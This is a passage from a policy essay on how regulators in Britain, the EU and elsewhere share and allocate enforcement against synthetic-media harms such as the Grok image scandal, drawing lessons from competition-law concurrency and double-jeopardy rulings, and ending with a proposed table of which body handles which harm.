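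Duplication looks more likely between countries. Ofcom and the European Commission are both examining how X assessed the risks of Grok and how it dealt with illegal images. A single global fix would have made one of these inquiries largely unnecessary. But X limited Grok by location, so a country without a law or an active regulator could not count on the protection another country had obtained. A second inquiry is therefore still useful, although the two teams could share technical findings where the law allows.

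Inside the EU, the stand-down rule prevented a second case of the same kind. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, had also responded to the images in the week before Ofcom opened its case (Law Society of Ireland, *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe*, 2026), but from 26 January it had to leave the matter to the European Commission. The rule does not bind the Irish Data Protection Commission, which opened its own inquiry three weeks later.

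The data protection cases show how overlap can serve as insurance, as Landau described. Authorities in Britain, Ireland and Canada are asking similar questions about the same safeguards. Canada published its findings first, and the others can compare them with their own evidence. If one authority runs out of staff or loses in court, the others can continue, though their decisions will protect only people in their own territory.

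### Why the decisions are slow

When Ofcom opened its case, Liz Kendall, then the UK technology secretary, said the public and the victims "will not accept any delay", according to Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X*. The next day, Figueiredo and Hersey (2026), in *Probe of X's Grok tests UK online safety enforcement pace*, doubted that the case would move fast. They cited the Online Safety Act's reliance on companies' risk assessments and how little Ofcom tells the public about what happens to those assessments.

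Ofcom must show a company its provisional findings and let the company reply. In February, Ofcom argued that a fair process makes decisions "robust, effective, and that they stick". Its concern about appeals is reasonable. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that the three companies went to court to resist demands for data about content moderation, and lost because they could not show that the demands were too burdensome. Law360 does not link that dispute to Grok, but the dispute shows that X will contest even the gathering of evidence.

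Musk accused the UK of wanting to suppress free speech, PoliticsHome reports. Ofcom replied in its January announcement that it does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to take down, and that the Act does not require them to restrict what people see in other countries. This answer is strong when the images are illegal to share. A careful procedure also helps Ofcom, because a rushed decision against the platform of one of the government's loudest critics would look political.

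Fair procedure explains why a final decision takes time, but not why Ofcom had reached no provisional decision after nine months. By January it had opened investigations into more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including one of £1 million against the pornography company AVS Group. X is far larger than a typical pornography site, and the investigation initially covered a wide range of duties. Ofcom said in October that narrowing the investigation would let it proceed in a "timely and efficient way", which implies that the original scope had slowed it down.

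Speed can also be a misleading measure of success. In the same October update, Ofcom reported that X had met its targets for reviewing reports of hate and terrorist content. According to Punto Informatico, Ofcom nevertheless doubted how well X's tools worked, apparently because removed material was reappearing. A quick decision on Grok would have the same weakness if the images remained easy to make.

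Ofcom could have issued a provisional decision in the spring on whether X updated its risk assessment before it let users edit strangers' photographs with Grok. The Act requires a platform to do this before it makes a significant change to its service, and checking whether X did is mostly a matter of documents and dates, which X had to supply on demand. An early decision on this duty would not have weakened the rest of the case, and Ofcom could have left the harder question, whether X's systems for finding and removing images were good enough, for later. A company planning a similar feature would then have known months ago what Ofcom expects it to do before the launch.

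## Writing the rules between agencies

The ICO says it stayed in close contact with Ofcom over Grok through the DRCF, a voluntary forum. Legislators can go further and specify in law who receives a report, who acts on it and who settles a disagreement between agencies. British competition law already does much of this, and its record since 2014 gives some idea of what such rules achieve.

### Shared powers in British competition law

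The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law across the British economy. Eight sector regulators, including Ofcom and the FCA, hold the same powers within their own industries, an arrangement called concurrency. *The Competition Act 1998 (Concurrency) Regulations 2014* set the rules for sharing cases.

A regulator that wants to investigate a company must first write to every other regulator that may have power over the case, and they must agree which of them will take it. If they cannot agree within a reasonable time, the CMA gives notice that it will decide. The others have five working days to comment, and the CMA must give a reasoned decision within ten working days of its notice. No regulator may investigate until the case is assigned, and afterwards only the chosen regulator may use these powers in the case.

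The Regulations therefore combine a case-allocation rule, a deadline for disputes and a stand-down rule. Their main benefit is that a company faces one competition investigation and knows who is running it. A case can move later if the regulators agree a transfer, or if the CMA takes it over after consulting the regulator. The CMA cannot take over a case once that regulator has given notice of a proposed decision.

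The results are modest. According to the CMA's *Review of the competition concurrency arrangements* (2024), sector regulators found two breaches of competition law in the ten years before the 2014 reforms and eight in the ten years after. Some of the rise may be due to the FCA gaining its powers in 2015 rather than to the reforms. Three of the eight regulators found no breaches after the reforms. Northern Ireland's utility regulator never opened a case, and the rail and water regulators ended their three cases by accepting promises from the companies. The CMA's *Annual report on concurrency for 2026* (2026) records that only two of the eight used their enforcement powers in 2025–26, and that no case in these industries ended in a finding of a breach.

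Critics told the CMA that sector regulators have more urgent duties and depend on good relations with the companies they supervise. Regulators that rarely bring cases also lose the specialists they need, which makes the next case harder. Even Ofgem, the energy regulator, which has about 1,500 staff, found it difficult to keep enough specialists. The critics also said the CMA holds back in industries that have their own regulator, which is the free-riding that Ting's model predicts.

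The CMA nevertheless concluded that shared powers produce more enforcement than it would manage alone, because sector regulators take cases it would not prioritise. It was judging a system it leads, and it acknowledged that the comparison is hard to make with certainty. Counting decisions also misses some results. The FCA has sent 59 letters asking financial firms to address specific competition concerns, and reports that many of them changed firms' behaviour faster than an investigation would have.

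By 2024, the CMA had never used its power to take over a case, because it resolved its concerns with regulators through discussion. The threat of losing a case may have made regulators easier to persuade, or the CMA may have been reluctant to offend its partners. Either way, the rules established which agency could act but did not ensure that any agency would.

### Getting a report to the right body

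Suppose a country receives 10,000 reports of synthetic media harm a year, and 10% are lost each time one body hands them to another, perhaps because nobody answers an email or a victim gives up when asked to explain everything again. If every report goes from the local police to the data protection authority, then to the communications regulator and finally to the body that can act, it is handed over three times, and only 7,290 reports arrive (10,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If a single intake office receives every report and sends it straight to the right body, 9,000 arrive.

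The intake office will sometimes choose the wrong body. If it misdirects a tenth of the 9,000 reports and those 900 have to move once more, 8,910 still arrive. A country that cannot create a single office can instead require each body to confirm receipt, so that the sender notices missing reports. If this recovers half of them, about 8,570 arrive after three hand-offs.

Many victims need help from two agencies, such as a regulator to get the image removed and the police to find the person who made it. The intake office should send the report to both at once. If 10% of reports are lost at each transfer, each agency then receives 9,000 of every 10,000 reports. If the regulator had to forward them to the police, the police would receive only 8,100.

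The 10% loss is a made-up example, and a government would have to find its own figure by following a sample of real reports. Hand-offs also take time. In Ohio, the local police passed James Strahler's case to the FBI about five months after the first woman came to them.

The DSA imposes a duty of this kind on national coordinators, which must pass on any complaint that belongs to another authority in their country. When referrals fail, it is usually because the first body treats a forwarded case as closed. The law should therefore make the intake office responsible for a report until another body accepts it in writing, and require the office to tell the victim which body that is. Someone in immediate danger should still be able to go straight to the police.

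A referral is of little use if the sender cannot legally include the evidence, so the country also needs an information-sharing gateway. Under the Concurrency Regulations, competition regulators may tell each other about suspected breaches. They must also have arrangements for exchanging drafts of their main decisions, including decisions to drop a case, which gives another regulator the chance to take the case up.

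Information-sharing gateways often fail because they cover too few bodies. The British gateway connects competition regulators, but one for deepfakes would also need to include the police, the election commission and the victims' helpline, and should limit what they share. Staff can usually match two cases using a web address and a digital fingerprint of the image, so they don't need to send the fake nude itself through several offices.

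### Deciding who acts

The Regulations require competition regulators to agree on who takes each case but do not name a default. For synthetic media, the law should name a default regulator for each type of harm, so that officials have to discuss only the unusual cases. Such a rule tends to fail when the law defines a regulator's cases by how a product works, as the gap in Ofcom's powers over chatbots shows. A definition based on what the image shows would last longer.

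The British timetable is also too slow for individual victims. Even a quickly resolved dispute can last ten working days after the CMA's notice, while platforms in the UK and the United States have 48 hours to remove an intimate image. Nobody may investigate while the regulators are deciding. The law should therefore separate urgent steps from the rest of the case. The first body to receive a report could order the image hidden or ask a bank to pause a payment, and the allocation rule would then determine who investigates the company.

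The deadline also requires a neutral body to settle disputes. In competition law, the CMA does this and can assign the case to itself. The intake office would be a better choice because it has no enforcement work of its own to protect.

#### Consulting before deciding

An agency sometimes has to interpret a law that another agency enforces. Germany's competition authority did this when it found that Meta had abused its dominant position, partly because Meta's terms on users' data broke the GDPR. The FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) reports the Court of Justice's ruling in Meta v Bundeskartellamt that a competition authority may find a GDPR breach if it needs to do so to prove the abuse. But it cannot depart from a data protection authority's decision on the same or similar terms.

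If no such decision exists, or its scope is unclear, the competition authority must consult the data protection authority and seek its cooperation. The competition authority can proceed if it receives no objection, or no reply within a reasonable time. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ decision in the Facebook case* (2023) explains that the data protection authority must in turn answer within a reasonable time.

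This rule prevents two authorities from giving a company contradictory interpretations of the same law, and prevents the consulted authority from blocking a case by not responding. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applies the same principle to platforms. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) call on the authorities that enforce the two laws to consult each other when a case involves the other's field.

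The weak point is that the Court did not define "reasonable time". A fast answer is possible. On 16 April 2026 the European Commission asked the EDPB about plans to make Google share search data with rivals, and the board's chair, Talus (2026), sent detailed comments 19 days later. For deepfake cases, the law should set a deadline in days and treat silence as consent.

Consultation on general policy can also be slow. More than three years after the Meta ruling, the EDPB (2026) and the Commission were still asking companies for examples of conflict between competition and data protection law to prepare joint guidelines.

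#### Standing down without giving up

The British and DSA stand-down rules are mandatory. EU competition law makes standing down optional for cases in several countries. Under Article 13 of Regulation 1/2003 (reproduced on vLex), an authority may suspend its case because another is dealing with the same conduct.

An optional rule avoids the DSA's weakness because the second body can still act if the first is slow, but the company may have to answer the same questions twice.

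A time limit would combine the two kinds of rule. The second body would hold off for twelve months, then regain its power to act unless the first had published provisional findings or explained the delay. This would put some pressure on a slow regulator, but could also push it into a weak provisional decision. The option to explain a delay is therefore important, and the first body should publish its explanation.

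### Two fines for the same conduct

If two agencies can act on the same conduct, a company may be fined twice. EU law forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence, and on 22 March 2022 the Court of Justice explained in two cases how this rule applies to regulators.

The first case concerned bpost, the Belgian postal company. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million in 2011 over its discounts for bulk mail, and 17 months later the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million over the same discounts. A court later annulled the first fine because it found no discrimination. Bpost argued that the competition authority could not punish it for conduct that a court had cleared.

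In Court of Justice of the European Union's *bpost (Competition* (2022), the judges held that two cases concern the same offence if the material facts are the same, even if the two laws protect different interests. But a second fine is still possible under three conditions:

- Clear rules let the company predict that both authorities might act, and that they will coordinate.
- The authorities actually coordinate their cases and bring them close together in time.
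- The total penalty matches the seriousness of the conduct.

The Court thought 17 months close enough for complex investigations, and left the Belgian court to check whether the authorities had really coordinated.

In the second case, Nordzucker, two German sugar producers had discussed the Austrian market by telephone. Austria's competition authority began court proceedings in 2010 and sought a fine against one of them, Südzucker. In 2014, before the Austrian courts had ruled, Germany's authority fined Südzucker €195.5 million in a decision that mentioned the call. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022) explains that Austria can act over the effects on its own market, provided that the German decision was not based on those effects. The Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *ECJ judgment on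 application of the non bis in idem principle published* adds that the protection against duplicate proceedings covers cases that can end only in a finding of a breach, without a fine.

These rulings matter for deepfakes because the Commission and the Irish Data Protection Commission are both examining Grok. If both fine the company for the same failure, the company can argue that it is being punished twice, and the authorities will need to show that they coordinated. The protection applies only to penalties that are criminal in nature, but judges consider a penalty's severity as well as its legal label, so fines of several per cent of worldwide turnover could well qualify. In a case like Nordzucker, two national authorities that fine the same nudify company should each state which country's victims their decision covers.

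A clause that credits one fine against another helps to meet the third condition. The Belgian competition authority took the postal fine into account when it set its own. With such a credit, the total penalty reflects the seriousness of what the company did, and the second authority does not have to abandon its case. But if the first fine is overturned on appeal, as happened in Belgium, the company has received a discount for a fine it does not owe. The law should let the second authority recalculate its fine within a fixed period after the judgment.

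### Searching for copies without breaking privacy law

Agencies can conflict even when they don't take the same case. One regulator may want a platform to search for abusive images while another limits how it may search. For example, the hash matching that Ofcom now expects involves processing photographs of people who have done nothing wrong. Data protection law requires a legal basis for that processing and limits it to what is necessary for its purpose.

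European data protection authorities have partly settled the conflict between the DSA and the GDPR. The DSA lets platforms search voluntarily for illegal content without losing their legal protection for users' posts. The EDPB (2026) reports that respondents to its consultation supported its view that "legitimate interest" may justify such searches under the GDPR. This legal basis lets a company use personal data for its own purposes if users' rights do not outweigh them. Digital Watch's *EDPB issues guidelines on GDPR-DSA tension for platforms* (2025) reports that the draft guidelines added duties to be transparent, ensure accuracy and assess privacy risks beforehand.

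Every platform still has to do this balancing itself, and a regulator may later disagree. In the Meta case, the Court also accepted a legal obligation as a basis for using personal data, provided the law imposing it serves a public interest and is proportionate. A statute that requires hash matching and sets limits on it would therefore give a platform a stronger legal basis than guidance that permits it.

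The details could go into a single rule that both regulators issue. For intimate images it might say:

- Platforms compare uploads only with images that a victim or a recognised helpline has reported.
- They discard the fingerprints of uploads that do not match.
- A person checks a match before the platform closes anyone's account.
- The platform hides a matching image at once, but keeps a sealed copy for the police for a fixed period.
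- Both regulators treat a platform that follows the rule as complying with both laws.

The fourth point deals with a related conflict, since a platform that deletes an image immediately may destroy evidence against whoever posted it. The last point gives companies a reason to follow the rule. A court could still find it unlawful, so the regulators would need to consult publicly and write down their reasons.

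The EU has a precedent for two authorities issuing a single text. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* (2025) announced draft guidelines, written jointly with the Commission, on the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act, the EU law on the largest digital companies. Both bodies will adopt the final version. The EDPB alone adopted the guidelines on the DSA, so a platform that follows them knows the data protection authorities' view but has no commitment from the Commission.

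Joint rules usually arrive late. The EDPB adopted its final guidelines on the DSA in September 2026, 31 months after the law applied in full. Legislators often leave regulators to reconcile a new law with data protection law, writing only that the new law applies "without prejudice" to it. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, points out that such clauses stop the newer law from overriding the GDPR but do not explain how a company can apply both to the same data. A better clause would delay a scanning duty until the two regulators had issued a joint rule, and would set a deadline for that rule.

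### Cases that nobody takes, and rules that stop working

Even a careful allocation will leave some cases out. A residual duty makes one named body handle them, so a victim of a new kind of fake does not have to wait for Parliament to amend the law. American workplace safety law comes close to such a duty, because *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling* lets OSHA fill gaps that other agencies leave.

The most common mistake is to describe a power as a duty. The CMA can enforce competition law in every industry, but it had no obligation to step in when Northern Ireland's utility regulator brought no cases. A residual duty on synthetic media should at least require the body to investigate or give the victim written reasons for refusing. The body also needs matching powers, such as the right to demand records and to ask a judge for a removal order, or it would have to accept cases it could do nothing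 about.

Legislators can use a review clause to see which of these rules regulators ignore. British competition law has one, backed by a sanction. The Competition and Markets Authority must report every year on how shared powers are working, and a minister can take competition powers away from most sector regulators, according to CMS Law-Now's *The Brave New World of UK Competition Law* (2014).

The reports have had small practical effects. The regulators held a workshop on finding cases in October 2025, after the ten-year review recommended one. The government has also proposed that sector regulators lose the power to send a market to the CMA for a full investigation, leaving them able only to recommend a review.

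A review is weaker if the lead agency writes it, or if it counts meetings and agreements. For synthetic media, a national audit office could follow a random sample of reports from the first complaint to the result. If a body had not used a power for two years, the minister would have to explain to Parliament why the body should keep it. This is fairer than removing the power automatically, because it may have deterred offenders or no suitable case may have come up.

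### An allocation table

The table applies these devices to the invented country with 10,000 reports. The country has an intake office, a communications regulator that covers both platforms and phone companies, a data protection authority, a financial regulator, an election commission and a body that detects foreign campaigns.

| Harm | Task | Body in charge | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Ordering removal of an image | Communications regulator | The victim gets an independent decision without going to court |
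| Sexual deepfakes | Supervising platforms and toolmakers | Communications regulator; the data protection authority can also act | Complaints show which companies are failing, and a second body may reach tools that the first cannot |
| Sexual deepfakes | Finding and charging offenders | Police | They can search homes and devices |
| Fraud | Stopping a payment | The victim's bank, under the financial regulator's rules | Money is hard to recover after a transfer |
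| Fraud | Scam adverts and calls | Communications regulator | It already supervises the companies that carry them |
| Fraud | Finding and charging offenders | Police | Scammers often work across several banks and platforms |
| Elections | A fake recording of a candidate | On-call judge | The judge does not depend on any candidate, and an appeal can finish before polling day |
| Elections | False information about how to vote | Election commission, by publishing a correction | It has the correct facts, and voters need them quickly |
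| Elections | Foreign campaigns | Detection body with no power to remove content | A mistaken warning is easier to correct than a mistaken deletion |
| Anything else | Investigating, or refusing with reasons | Communications regulator | Most new fakes will spread through companies it supervises |

Only the table's row on nudify tools gives two public bodies the same task. Failing to catch one of these tools does lasting damage, while a second investigation mainly costs money, so the overlap is probably worthwhile. The two bodies would share evidence through the gateway and credit each other's fines. For candidates, the table gives the decision to one judge, because every extra body that can remove political speech adds mistaken removals.

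Some reports belong in two rows. A sexual deepfake of a candidate should go to the communications regulator, because she needs the same quick removal as any other victim. A scam advert with a candidate's face should follow the fraud rows unless it also asks people to vote a certain way. The law can settle most such cases with a fixed order: sexual deepfakes first, then fraud, then elections. The intake office would decide the rest within one working day.

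The biggest risk in this design is overload at the communications regulator, which appears in four rows. Like eSafety, it would need a separate budget for individual images and published removal times. The data protection authority's power to act alone gives some further protection, but the British competition record suggests it will use that power only if it has trained staff and money for these cases.
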